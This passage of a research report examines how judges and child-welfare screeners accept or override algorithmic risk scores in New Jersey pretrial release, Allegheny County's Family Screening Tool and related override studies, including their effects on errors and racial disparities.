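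At the time, a court rule let judges treat a recommendation against release as *prima facie* evidence, enough to overcome the presumption of release unless rebutted. In *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018), which also decided Travis's appeal, the New Jersey Supreme Court removed that language from the rule. The court held that a recommendation based only on the type of charge cannot by itself justify detention, except for murder and charges punishable by life imprisonment, where the legislature had set a presumption of detention.

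The legislature had presumed release for first-degree robbery. The judiciary's matrix recommended detention for that charge, and the judiciary's rule made the recommendation sufficient evidence to overcome the presumption. Together, the matrix and the rule could have turned a presumption of release into a presumption of detention without a vote in the legislature.

Prosecutors asked the court to keep the old rule for recommendations that come from high scores. The court declined, saying that two standards would cause confusion, but it did not resolve how much a high score alone can prove. Judges must still consider every recommendation and may "rely heavily" on it as part of the overall analysis. *Loomis* also required reasons beyond the score. The New Jersey ruling is easier to apply, though, because a reviewer can see whether a charge alone produced the recommendation, but not how much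 weight a judge gave a COMPAS score.

*Criminal Justice Reform* (Grant, 2018), a directive from the courts' administrative director, set out how detained defendants could reopen their cases. The court had limited this relief to people detained solely on a recommendation that was based only on a charge outside the statutory presumption. Any other stated reason kept the detention order in force. Travis had already pleaded guilty to a lesser robbery charge, and the court dismissed his appeal as moot.

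By contrast, a judge had ordered Jonathan Mercedes's release even though the matrix recommended against it in both of his cases, a shooting and a later drug arrest. In the drug case he scored 5 for failure to appear and 6 for new criminal activity, partly because the PSA counted the shooting as a charge pending at the time of the drug offence. The judge "look[ed] behind the numbers" and discounted that entry, saying that without it the recommendation would have been to release.

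The Supreme Court agreed that the entry was wrong. Police had arrested Mercedes for both matters on the same day, so the shooting could not yet count as a pending charge. A wrong arrest date in the paperwork may have caused the mistake. A New Jersey judge can correct such an entry immediately, whereas a Louisiana prisoner with a similar error in his record would never reach an official who could both see it and release him.

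Mercedes did not go free as a result. The justices thought the judge who departed from the recommendation had given too little weight to nine missed court dates, had wrongly treated two drug convictions as one, and should not have discounted the drug evidence by doubting an informant. They sent the case back for a new decision and kept Mercedes's release on hold.

Justice Albin agreed with the ruling but noted that the matrix still recommended detention based on charges for which the law presumes release, and that a judge who followed that presumption still had to explain the decision. He hoped the judiciary would reconsider the matrix. The November 2024 version still recommends against release for first-degree robbery, and now also does so for some home invasion burglaries.

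### The gun law and the figures that exist

In 2022 the legislature passed a law requiring pretrial staff to recommend against release for certain gun offences, so recommendations for those charges no longer depend on any score. Grant (2022), in *Criminal Justice Reform*, told the courts about the requirement when they amended the rule and the matrix to match.

Lawmakers can mistake a recommendation for a decision. In budget questions answered in 2026, the legislature asked how many people had been charged under the gun provisions "and thus denied pretrial release". The New Jersey Judiciary replied that the law had changed only the recommendation. The prosecutor must still file a motion, and the judge still decides.

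Its answer includes a figure close to a rate of agreement between judges and the matrix. In the year to June 2025, prosecutors and police brought 162 charges under nine gun provisions for which the matrix automatically recommends against release. Sixteen were brought on a summons, so detention was not available. Judges detained the defendants facing 74 of the other 146 charges, or 50.7 per cent. But the judiciary could not say in how many cases prosecutors had asked for detention, or how often one person faced several charges, so the remaining half cannot all be counted as judges overriding the matrix.

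The wider official figures count judges' orders but don't match each order to its recommendation. The table uses the 2017 report and the New Jersey Courts report for 2020.

| Initial decision | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Release without monitoring | 3,330 (7.8%) | 2,152 (6.8%) |
| Level 1 | 9,144 (21.5%) | 6,021 (18.9%) |
| Level 2 | 6,581 (15.5%) | 5,449 (17.1%) |
| Level 3 | 11,703 (27.5%) | 9,164 (28.8%) |
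| Level 3 with home detention or electronic monitoring | 3,686 (8.7%) | 2,484 (7.8%) |
| Detention | 8,043 (18.9%) | 6,604 (20.7%) |

Judges granted 57.4 per cent of the detention motions they decided in 2017 and 52.2 per cent in 2020, so they refused many of prosecutors' requests. These rates do not measure how often judges follow the matrix, because prosecutors can seek detention against its advice and can decline to seek it when the matrix recommends against release. The state could make this measurable by publishing each recommendation alongside the prosecutor's request and the resulting order.

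The judiciary does publish checks on the PSA itself. In the New Jersey Courts report for 2022 to 2024, 10.9 to 13 per cent of released defendants with the lowest score for new criminal activity faced a new charge before their case or the follow-up period ended, compared with 58.2 to 66.2 per cent of those with the highest score. The violence flag separates people less sharply. Of released defendants with the flag, 15.8 to 20.3 per cent faced a new violent charge, compared with about 8 per cent of those without it.

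More than three quarters of the flagged defendants whom judges released faced no new violent charge during the follow-up, yet a flag plus a violent current charge produces a recommendation against release. Judges had presumably detained some of the most dangerous flagged defendants, which would make the released group look safer than flagged defendants overall. Even so, these figures are a good reason to give the defendant a hearing before acting on the flag. They don't show whether judges can tell which flagged defendants are dangerous better than the score can.

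The system is also larger than its designers planned for. About 46,000 people were on pretrial monitoring in 2025, up from fewer than 19,000 in 2018. In January 2025 there were 115 defendants per staff member, and in 2026 the New Jersey Judiciary asked for another $12.4 million to fill the programme's posts. Since September 2024, courts have been able to lower the monitoring level of defendants who comply with their conditions, so someone like Moss can revise the recommendation's effect after release.

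A further amendment, which took effect on 12 January 2026, gives courts more time to decide on detention in firearm cases while they wait for ballistic tests. The defendant stays in jail during that time. When asked, the judiciary said it knew of no way to measure how well each change to the law had worked.

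## Allegheny County: child abuse call screeners and the Family Screening Tool

Staff on the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, usually decide whether to investigate a family without hearing from it, unlike New Jersey judges, who hear from both sides before they accept or reject a recommendation. Since August 2016 the hotline staff have had a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that uses county records. If the score is very high or very low, the software may enter a default decision, which a supervisor can override.

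### One call, from report to decision

In an invented example, a teacher calls to report that Dana, aged nine, often arrives hungry and has missed three weeks of school. She lives with her mother and 14-year-old brother.

State staff first assign the report to one of two legal categories. The county must investigate allegations such as physical or sexual abuse, whatever the score. It may close other reports, such as those about neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, without investigating. Staff use the score only for this second category, which includes Dana's report. The category made up 11,751 of the 15,768 reports in 2017, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

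The screener writes down the teacher's account, checks whether the family already has an open case, and looks up everyone in the household in the county's data warehouse and in court records. She then rates the report for risk and for the threat to the child's safety, each from 1 to 3. She runs the tool only after making these ratings. One screener complained in Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), an evaluation for the county, that the ratings lock once the score appears. The lock serves the same purpose as the preliminary decisions Green described.

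The tool calculates a score from 1 to 20 for each child in the household and shows the screener only the highest. The screener recommends investigating the report or closing it, and a supervisor approves or changes the recommendation. Before deciding, the supervisor can send someone to visit the home, and must do so if a child is under four. Before 2016, screeners collected the information and supervisors decided without a score.

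If the supervisor orders an investigation, a caseworker from a regional office visits the home. The caseworker never sees the score.

### What a score of 16 predicts

The model estimates the chance that a judge will order a child removed from home within two years. It sorts children into twenty risk groups, so a score of 16 is a position on that scale, not a 16 per cent chance. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score more loosely, as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years.

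Removal is an imperfect measure of harm. A child who suffers unnoticed at home counts as a success for the model, and a child removed without good reason counts as a correctly predicted danger. The county defends the measure on the grounds that a judge decides each removal and all parties have lawyers, which makes the outcome reasonably independent of the child welfare agency. This defense is only partly convincing, because the agency's investigators influence which families come before a judge.

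Hospital records are a better check on the score, because doctors treat injuries without consulting the agency. In the county's validation of the first version, 0.65 per cent of children with the highest score had a hospital visit for self-inflicted injury or suicide, compared with 0.03 per cent of those with the lowest. The score therefore detects some real danger, although more than 99 per cent of children with the highest score had no such visit.

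Given one child whom a judge later removed from home and one who stayed, the second version of the model, introduced in November 2018, gives the removed child the higher score about three times in four. This is similar to the success rate of Colorado's parole scale. The model uses birth records, jail and juvenile probation records, and earlier contact with child protection, including reports that investigators found nothing to support. Race is not an input, but several inputs are associated with it.

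The first version had also estimated the chance that someone would report the family again if staff closed the case. The county dropped that estimate because it was less closely linked to serious abuse, and because calls to the hotline are the most racially disproportionate step in the process. At the screeners' request, the county also added the current allegation to the model. Managers had left it out because they thought screeners could weigh it alongside the score, but including it gave staff more confidence in the score.

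As of April 2017, about one report in ten had no score because the county had only basic details, such as age and address, about everyone involved.

### Two defaults and the discretion between them

The county has changed the rules for its defaults twice.

| In force from | Default is to investigate | Default is to close |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Removal score of 18 or more | No such default |
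| 29 November 2018 | Score of 18 to 20, with at least one child under 16 | Score of 1 to 10, with all children aged 12 or over |
| 26 October 2019 | Same as in 2018 | Score of 1 to 12, with all children aged 7 or over |

*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) puts the age limit for the high-risk rule at 16 or under, slightly higher than the limit the county gives. In 2024 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services still described the 2019 rules as current.

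When one of the defaults applies, the screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" or "low-risk protocol" instead of a number. Neither applies to Dana's family, whose score of 16 is only advisory. A score of 18 would make an investigation the default. A score of 10 would now make closing the report the default, but would not have in early 2019, because Dana is under 12. If she had a three-year-old sister, the low-risk protocol would not apply at any score.

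A supervisor who closes a high-risk report must write a justification but does not have to choose her reasons from a set list. Published accounts differ on whether screening in a low-risk report requires a supervisor. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince describe the supervisor as the person who overrides the low-risk default, while Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, write that no supervisor's approval is needed.

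Hiding the number prevents a supervisor considering an override from seeing whether the score is a marginal 18 or a 20, a difference that might reasonably affect her decision.

### How often supervisors override the default

Between December 2016 and November 2018, staff investigated 61 per cent of the reports that the first version of the tool marked as "mandatory" investigations, and supervisors overrode the default for the other 39 per cent. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) also gives investigation rates of 47 per cent for high scores below the mandatory range, 42 per cent for medium scores, 31 per cent for low scores and 23 per cent for reports with no score.

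The county explains the overrides by saying that many of the children were older and the allegations did not feel like abuse or neglect to staff. The model rated these children as high risk because of their long histories with the agency. Managers pointed out that the hospital data confirmed a higher risk of injury for these teenagers, but accepted that some might do better with support outside the child welfare system. The age limit added in November 2018 removed households with only older teenagers from the default, which brought the rule closer to what supervisors were already doing.

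Later figures come from the second of two evaluations that the county commissioned from Stanford University. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared reports from January 2015 to July 2016, before the tool was introduced, with reports from late October 2019 to early October 2020. They also calculated scores for the children in the earlier reports. The adjusted rates allow for differences in age, race, family history and other factors.

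| Risk group | Investigated before | Investigated after | Before, adjusted | After, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk protocol | 31.3% | 19.5% | 33.0% | 25.5% |
| Low | 36.3% | 26.9% | 33.6% | 29.0% |
| Medium | 46.5% | 40.0% | 44.6% | 40.8% |
| High | 51.9% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 51.6% |
| High-risk protocol | 50.8% | 81.9% | 55.8% | 77.2% |

In the later period, staff overrode about 18 in 100 high-risk defaults and 19 in 100 low-risk ones. The high-risk rate is not directly comparable with the earlier 39 in 100, because the later rates count each child in each episode of reports. They also include families with an open case, whose new reports have gone to a full investigation almost automatically since July 2019.

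The adjusted rates come closer to measuring deference. Of 100 similar children in the high-risk group, staff would have investigated about 56 before the tool and 77 after. The difference of 21 is an estimate of the combined effect of the score, the default and the policy changes that came with them. The coronavirus pandemic began halfway through the later period, and the evaluators warn that their adjustments probably do not fully account for it.

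The adjusted rate hardly changed just below the high-risk protocol, where staff see a high score but no default. This suggests that the default influenced decisions at the top of the scale more than the score did, much as Albright found that Kentucky's judges responded to the recommendation itself. At the lower end, staff investigated fewer children both under the low-risk protocol and with low and medium scores outside it, so the score alone may have had some influence there.

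The defaults raised agreement with the model less than managers had expected. In 2019 the county reported "only minimal additional concurrence" and considered stronger measures for very high and very low scores.

### When the tool displayed wrong scores

During the tool's first year, a fault made it display wrong scores for some reports. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used the fault to test whether staff followed whatever score they saw. For each affected report, they compared the score on the screen with the score the tool should have produced.

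Suppose, with invented figures, that staff normally investigate 35 per cent of reports that score 6 and 50 per cent of those that score 16. The fault displays a 16 for a group of reports that should have scored 6. If staff investigate half of these reports, they are following the displayed score, but if they investigate 35 per cent, something else is guiding them.

Staff's actual decisions matched the correct scores more closely than they matched the displayed scores. The researchers also compared 2015–16 with the tool's first year and found that decisions became more closely aligned with children's risk of removal, so staff apparently did not just ignore the tool. This comparison is weaker evidence because the county changed other rules when it introduced the score, including which families get a home visit before a decision.

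The Allegheny County Department of Human Services interprets the study as showing that staff find the score helpful without relying on it too much. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe a more limited test. The fault affected only a small fraction of reports, and the displayed score was usually close to the correct one. Staff need little independent judgment to avoid being misled by a 15 that should have been a 14. The study would be stronger evidence of independence if most of the errors had been large.

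It is also unclear whether staff detected the errors. They had the same records that the tool used, along with the caller's account, and some had made up their minds before they ran it. In Hornby Zeller's first survey, two months after the launch, nearly a third of the screeners who replied said they rarely or never used the score to inform their recommendation. A family is protected from a wrong score whether staff detect the error or ignore the score, but the protection from ignoring it would weaken if the county persuaded staff to use it more.

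The defaults have also changed since then. If a fault today raised a family's score from 16 to 18, the screener would see a label instead of a number, and the software would enter a decision to investigate. A supervisor could still reverse that decision, but she would have to notice the problem and write a justification. Staff who resisted small errors in 2016 might resist them less reliably now.

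### What screeners think the score misses

Screeners' accounts help explain why they disagree with the tool. Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed them for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarises. The screeners used the details of an allegation to work out what had happened in the family and why, then decided whether to rely on the score or overrule it. A teacher's description of Dana's lunches and absences can help a screener work this out, whereas the model turns the allegation and the family's history into variables and weights.

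Several of the 18 screeners in Hornby Zeller's second survey made similar points. One wrote that the score "frequently has nothing to do with what is actually going on". Others said it could not allow for out-of-date information or for services that were already improving a family's situation. Half of the respondents were confident the tool could assess risk accurately, and 72 per cent said they occasionally saw a score that seemed wrong.

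Some of the staff whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. They also felt that managers discounted their feedback. This is what we would expect from Green's argument about one-sided paperwork, and the county's own publications make the complaint believable. In them, the county treats low agreement as a problem to work on, and in 2024 it planned to give screeners individual feedback on overrides that improve or weaken their performance. Such feedback could be useful if based on what later happened to the children, but agreement with the score would be a poor measure of a screener's work.

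The two studies differ on how well staff understand the tool. In the survey, 94 per cent said they understood what the score predicts and 89 per cent said they understood the data behind it. The interviewees did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them, and some reran it with slightly different details to find out. The interviews are more convincing, because survey respondents could say they understood the tool without having to explain it. A screener who does not know what went into a score cannot easily tell whether it already accounts for her concern.

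Workload can affect how screeners use the score more than their opinion of the model does. In late 2017, when calls rose and the office was short of staff, screeners sorted reports by how serious they sounded before running the score. A week or two later, some reports in the least serious pile turned out to have high scores. The county noticed this almost by luck and has since started monitoring the delays. During those weeks, the formal right to override the score mattered little because staff were making the first decision without the score.

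### Whether decisions improved

The first Stanford evaluation compared about 31,000 children reported before the tool was introduced with about 34,000 reported afterwards. It counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the investigator opened a case or someone reported the child again within two months. By that measure accuracy rose, although part of the gain faded over time. Investigators did not know the scores, so the scores could not directly influence whether they opened a case.

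The evaluation found no improvement in consistency among the 11 screeners with enough cases to compare, though it could have detected only a large change. Among children whose reports staff closed, those aged four to six became slightly more likely to be the subject of another report. The county attributes this to a change in its rule on home visits, which used to cover children under seven and now covers only those under four. This explanation is plausible, but it means the county introduced the tool together with a change that may have caused it to miss some children who needed help. Its conclusion that there was "no evidence of unintended adverse effects" therefore seems too generous.

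Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared reports where staff used the score with reports of abuse, which the county must always investigate. If an outcome changed equally for both kinds of report, the score probably did not cause the change. Removals within 180 days of an investigation fell from 8.0 to 5.3 per cent of children where staff had used the score, but they also fell by a third where the score played no part.

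The evidence on closed reports is better. Before the tool was introduced, 6.5 per cent of children whose reports staff closed had another report within 180 days that led to services. That rate fell to 3.8 per cent afterwards, while the equivalent rate after abuse reports stayed at about 6 per cent. Staff may have become better at choosing which reports to close. The evaluators claim only modest improvements overall, partly because three years separated the two periods and the pandemic disrupted the second.

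Until March 2019, the county automatically opened a case if an investigation reached its sixtieth day without a decision. After state policy changed, it automatically declined to open one. The share of investigations that led to services then dropped noticeably, which makes that share a less reliable sign of whether the tool was selecting the right families.

### Two comparisons of racial disparity

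Black residents make up 13.5 per cent of the county's population, but more than half of the reports involve a Black child. By the end of 2017, 47 per cent of Black children had scored 15 or more, compared with 39 per cent of white children. Critics feared the tool would add to an existing inequality. Two groups of researchers have since reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

Cheng and colleagues, in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), found that staff decisions were less racially unequal than the score alone would have produced. Rittenhouse and colleagues instead compared decisions before and after the tool was introduced. They found that disparities shrank once staff had it, so in their account the tool made staff decisions less unequal.

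Cheng's and Rittenhouse's findings can both be true. Suppose that the investigation rate for Black children exceeds the rate for white children by 10 percentage points when staff decide alone, by 15 when the score decides alone, and by 7 when staff decide with the score. Cheng's comparison, between 15 and 7, shows the value of letting staff override the score. Rittenhouse's, between 10 and 7, shows the effect of giving staff the score. We can't judge from either comparison whether a gap of 7 points is fair, because nobody knows the true rate of maltreatment in either group.

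Rittenhouse and colleagues call Cheng's exercise "purely theoretical", because the county never intended the tool to work without people. The exercise also depends on an assumed cut-off score for investigating a report. But the comparison is the right one for anyone who wants to limit overrides, as the county considered doing in 2019, because the more often staff follow the score, the closer the results will be to what the score alone would produce.

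The measured effect of introducing the tool on racial disparities depends on the figures used. Before the tool, referrals involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than those involving white children. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the tool reduced this gap by 31 per cent, and the gap between Black and white children with the same score by 48 per cent. The racial gap in removals from home after an investigation shrank by about 1.7 percentage points, or 48 per cent. To check that wider trends did not explain the change in removals, the researchers used abuse reports that the county must investigate as a comparison group.

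Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they helped build the tool and still work with the county. The county did not commission the analysis, but it quotes an earlier draft, from 2023, in which the reduction in the removal gap was 73 per cent, so the estimate is sensitive to how the researchers do the analysis.

The county also cites the second Stanford evaluation as showing a 32 per cent reduction in the racial gap in investigations. That figure refers to the fall in the adjusted gap from 5.0 to 3.4 percentage points, a change whose margin of error includes zero. The unadjusted gap grew from 6.7 points before the tool to 13.5 points afterwards.

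The adjusted figures compare children in similar risk groups. If Black children more often receive the highest scores, and the default is to investigate the highest scorers, the overall gap can widen even while staff treat Black and white children with similar scores more equally. The new rule for families with open cases may also have contributed. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the unadjusted gap fell too, but they counted reports, while the Stanford researchers counted children, and the two studies covered different years. The evidence is fairly good that staff now treat Black and white children with similar scores more equally, but it is much less certain that Black families as a whole face fewer investigations relative to white families.

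In the high-risk group, the county reached near equality by investigating more children of both races. The adjusted investigation rate rose from 51.6 to 78.3 per cent for white children and from 58.7 to 77.6 per cent for Black children. This is an improvement if the investigations find children in danger whom staff used to miss. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that they do, because both missed cases and needless investigations became less common in each group. However, they judge this by whether a removal followed, so their argument has the same weakness as the score.

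### The county's reply and the tool's status

Parents, lawyers and social workers have raised wider objections. Stapleton and colleagues held seven discussion groups with 35 people for a 2022 study, *Imagining New Futures Beyond Predictive Systems in Child Welfare*. Participants saw predictive tools as more surveillance by an agency that punishes families, and wanted the money spent on the tools to go to families instead. They also wanted families to have more say in how agencies use such tools.

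The Allegheny County Department of Human Services replies that the concerns "did not appear justified", and that nobody had shown the participants the evidence on racial gaps. It cites the Stanford evaluations, the work by Rittenhouse and colleagues, and a randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado. It also argues that the fair comparison is with the old system, in which staff investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that the tool made decisions worse, but it does not address people who object to the investigations themselves, or who want a say in the policy even if the tool is accurate.

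Oregon stopped using an algorithm in its child welfare agency after similar concerns about its effect on Black families, and California abandoned its plans for one. In 2026 Allegheny County still described the tool on its website as part of its screening process, intended to support professional judgement without replacing it.

### What a family can find out or contest

The county's accounts of call screening include no step at which a family can see the score or respond to it. If Dana's report leads to an investigation, her mother may learn of it only when a caseworker arrives. The caseworker does not know the score, and the judge would not know it either if the county later asked to remove the children.

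By that stage the parents, the children and the county all have lawyers, and the parents can contest the evidence that their home is unsafe. They cannot contest the score that helped start the investigation, but the score is not part of the case against them. This makes the lack of a hearing easier to defend than Louisiana's cancelled parole hearings. The hotline makes more than 80 decisions a day, and a hearing before each one would delay help for a child in danger. Under the *Mathews* test, that would count heavily against requiring one.

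During an investigation, the caseworker may speak to Dana's teachers and relatives and collect medical information. Even if she finds nothing, the report can raise the family's score the next time someone calls, until the county deletes it. The county says it deletes unfounded reports after one year and 120 days. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince add that since 2015 the county has kept information on some reports that the state's database erases, for use in future assessments and research, so it is unclear when an old accusation stops affecting a family.

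Mistakes in the records are harder to justify than the absence of a hearing. The software that matches people across databases misses some duplicates, so a score can leave out information held under a second identity. Screeners can report a score that looks wrong, but Dana's mother would know better than they do whether a jail record was hers.

Keeping the score from investigators protects their findings from its influence, but it also means that the official who meets the family usually cannot check the records behind the score. Once the investigation has ended, the county could send the family a list of the records the tool used, which would let them correct errors without losing that protection. The tool calculates a new score for each report, so it would use the corrected records if anyone called about Dana again.

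## Three studies of whether overrides improve decisions

An official who overrides a score may know something that the score leaves out, or may be making a mistake. It is hard to tell which from how the overridden cases turned out, because outcomes exist only for the decision the official made. Nobody learns whether a defendant detained by a judge would have come to court, or whether investigating a report that a hotline worker closed would have prevented an injury.

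### Why a raw comparison misleads

Suppose an instrument recommends release for 100 defendants and detention for another 100. A judge overrides it 20 times in each direction, so she releases 100 people, as many as the instrument would have. The last two columns show two possibilities for how many people in each row police would have rearrested if she had released everyone.

| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Defendants | Rearrested | Possibility A | Possibility B |
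|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Released | 80 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Release | Detained | 20 | Unknown | 10 | 1 |
| Detain | Released | 20 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Detain | Detained | 80 | Unknown | Not needed | Not needed |

In the court's records, the rearrest rate is 25 per cent for people released against the recommendation and 10 per cent for those released in line with it. The instrument had already rated the first group as riskier, so the gap may show only that its ratings were right on average, not that the overrides were harmful.

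A fair test compares the real judge with one who follows every recommendation, and who would have released the 20 people in the second row instead of the 20 in the third. Police rearrested 13 of the people the real judge released. Following the instrument would have led to 18 rearrests under possibility A and 9 under possibility B. The real judge's overrides therefore either prevented five rearrests or caused four, and the court's records are the same in both cases.

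Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Collecting more of the same records does not solve it. Researchers need some randomness, such as a lottery that decides which cases come with a score or which judge hears them.

### One judge in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to free someone on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to set cash bail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, describes a trial there as the first field experiment of its kind. In randomly selected cases, the judge received a report from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the points formula that New Jersey uses, and a recommendation from a local matrix. In the other cases, the same judge decided without the report.

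*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial.

| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Report hidden | Report shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
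| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

The judge agreed with the recommendation in 70 per cent of cases when it was hidden and about 76 per cent when it was shown, so deference accounts for only about 5.6 percentage points of the agreement. The judge set cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way, so the report had more effect on which defendants had to pay than on the number who did.

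To find out whether those changes were improvements, the researchers counted two kinds of error: signature bonds for people who then missed court or committed a crime, and cash bail for people who would have behaved well without it. The records show only the first kind.

The lottery makes it possible to measure how much the report changes the hidden error. Suppose each group has 100 arrestees, and the same unknown number in each, S, would behave well on a signature bond. Without the report, the judge gives signature bonds to 60 of these S arrestees, so S − 60 get cash bail needlessly. With the report, the judge gives signature bonds to 63, so S − 63 get cash bail needlessly. The report therefore prevents three needless bail orders, whatever S is.

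Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of error, or in the two combined, for missed court dates, new crime or new violent crime. The estimates were fairly precise, so a large improvement is unlikely. In cases where the matrix recommended cash bail, seeing the report did not make the judge noticeably better at choosing which recommendations to override.

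The trial had no group in which the score alone decided, but the researchers could still compare the score with the judge, because their results can differ only in cases where they disagree. If the matrix recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, the records show how the arrestee behaved. If the matrix recommended a signature bond and the judge set cash bail, nobody knows how the arrestee would have behaved on a signature bond, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results the score could have achieved.

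Even with this allowance, following the score alone would have led to more needless bail than the judge imposed, with or without the report. Whether that makes the score worse overall depends on how much a needless bail order matters compared with a missed offence or court date. For missed court dates, the judge deciding without the report clearly did better if a needless order counts at least 1.63 times as much as a missed date. For new violent crime, the judge did better even if a needless order counts only 0.35 times as much as a missed offence. At lower weights, the data did not show which did better, and the score alone was not shown to do better at any weight the researchers tried.

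Part of this result reflects the matrix's harshness more than poor prediction. The matrix recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of cases, and the judge imposed it in about 25 per cent. Only about 5 per cent of the arrestees later committed a new violent crime. When an outcome is that rare, a decision maker who sets bail less often will usually make fewer total errors, even without being better at identifying dangerous people. A more lenient matrix built on the same scores might have done better.

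The researchers also had Llama 3, an open-source language model that newer ones now outperform, decide the cases from the PSA's inputs. It too was harsher than the judge and set bail unnecessarily more often.

They then searched for the best rule for when to show the judge the PSA report. For predicting new crime, the best rule was to show it only when both main scores were fairly high and the violence flag was on. Even that rule would have corrected only about one decision in 100.

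Ben-Michael and colleagues published their final version in September 2025 and still describe the results as an illustration of the method, because they come from interim data. The analysis assumes that reports in earlier cases do not influence the judge's decisions in later ones. A judge who reads hundreds of PSA reports might learn how the formula works and apply it when the report is hidden, and the trial would then understate the report's effect.

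### Judges and an algorithm at the same release rate

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) accounted for harshness directly. They studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges saw a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, dates the decisions to between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges often overrode the recommendations but did respond to them, since release rates fell sharply at the score where the advice changed from release to detention.

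The researchers compared each judge with a hypothetical rule that releases the same share of defendants as the judge does, starting with those who have the lowest risk scores. A judge who overrides only because she wants to release more people will do exactly as well as the rule. She does worse only if she releases riskier people than the rule would have.

The researchers still needed to know how everyone below a given score would have behaved if released, including those whom judges detained. Cases reached the city's judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Suppose three judges release different shares of the defendants below a certain score.

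| Judge | Share released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 10% |
| Middling | 80% | 11% |
| Lenient | 90% | 12% |
| Imaginary judge who releases everyone | 100% | 13% (estimated) |

The last row extends the pattern of the first three. If that score is the cut-off at which the rule releases 80 per cent of defendants, the rule's misconduct rate is 13 per cent. If a real judge also releases 80 per cent of her defendants, and 16 per cent of those released miss court or face a new arrest, she has done three percentage points worse than the rule.

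On average, the real judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than they would have by overriding at random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm, and their overrides were fairer as well as more accurate. Angelova and colleagues kept the 90 per cent figure when they published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

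The better judges resembled the others in demographics, politics and years of experience, though far fewer had worked in law enforcement. They were not simply stricter or more lenient, and they overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, for defendants who looked similar on paper.

The better and weaker judges differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. To test this, the researchers trained a second model to predict each group's release decisions from the facts available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, so they must have been adding something useful to those facts. The weaker judges did worse than the model of theirs, which suggests that the extra information mostly made them inconsistent.

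The weaker judges gave too much weight to factors such as an out-of-state address. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release. They relied more on cash bail, while the better judges more often ordered treatment or counselling. In a survey, the weaker judges put much more importance on demographic factors such as race, and the better judges on mental health, substance abuse and money.

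These results cast serious doubt on the idea that a judge's discretion corrects an algorithm's errors. They depend on two assumptions: that the pattern across judges extends to defendants whom nobody released, and that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct. The first held up when the researchers extended the pattern in other ways. The second is reasonable in this city, because the law required judges to consider nothing else, but it would not hold for a parole board that must also weigh the seriousness of a crime.

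Making the score binding would have improved the average decision in this city, but it would also have prevented the good overrides made by the best judges. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight rule suits every judge. But separate rules for good and bad judges would be awkward, because a court could identify the good ones only after years of decisions, and a defendant's right to an override would depend on who heard the case.

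Public pressure doesn't seem to help either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed advice to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. This fits Albright's explanation for Kentucky, that a recommendation protects a judge from blame.

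### Fewer injuries without closer agreement

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties, where teams of about five child protection workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. Their tool resembles Allegheny County's and uses the same 20-point scale for the risk of removal from home, but it sets no default and leaves out the current allegation. The score comes mostly from the family's past contact with the agency.

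From November 2020 to March 2022, a lottery determined whether workers could see the scores for each of 4,681 children. Siblings received the same assignment, and a child kept it if someone reported the family again. Workers did not have to consult the tool, but they recorded its scores in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see them.

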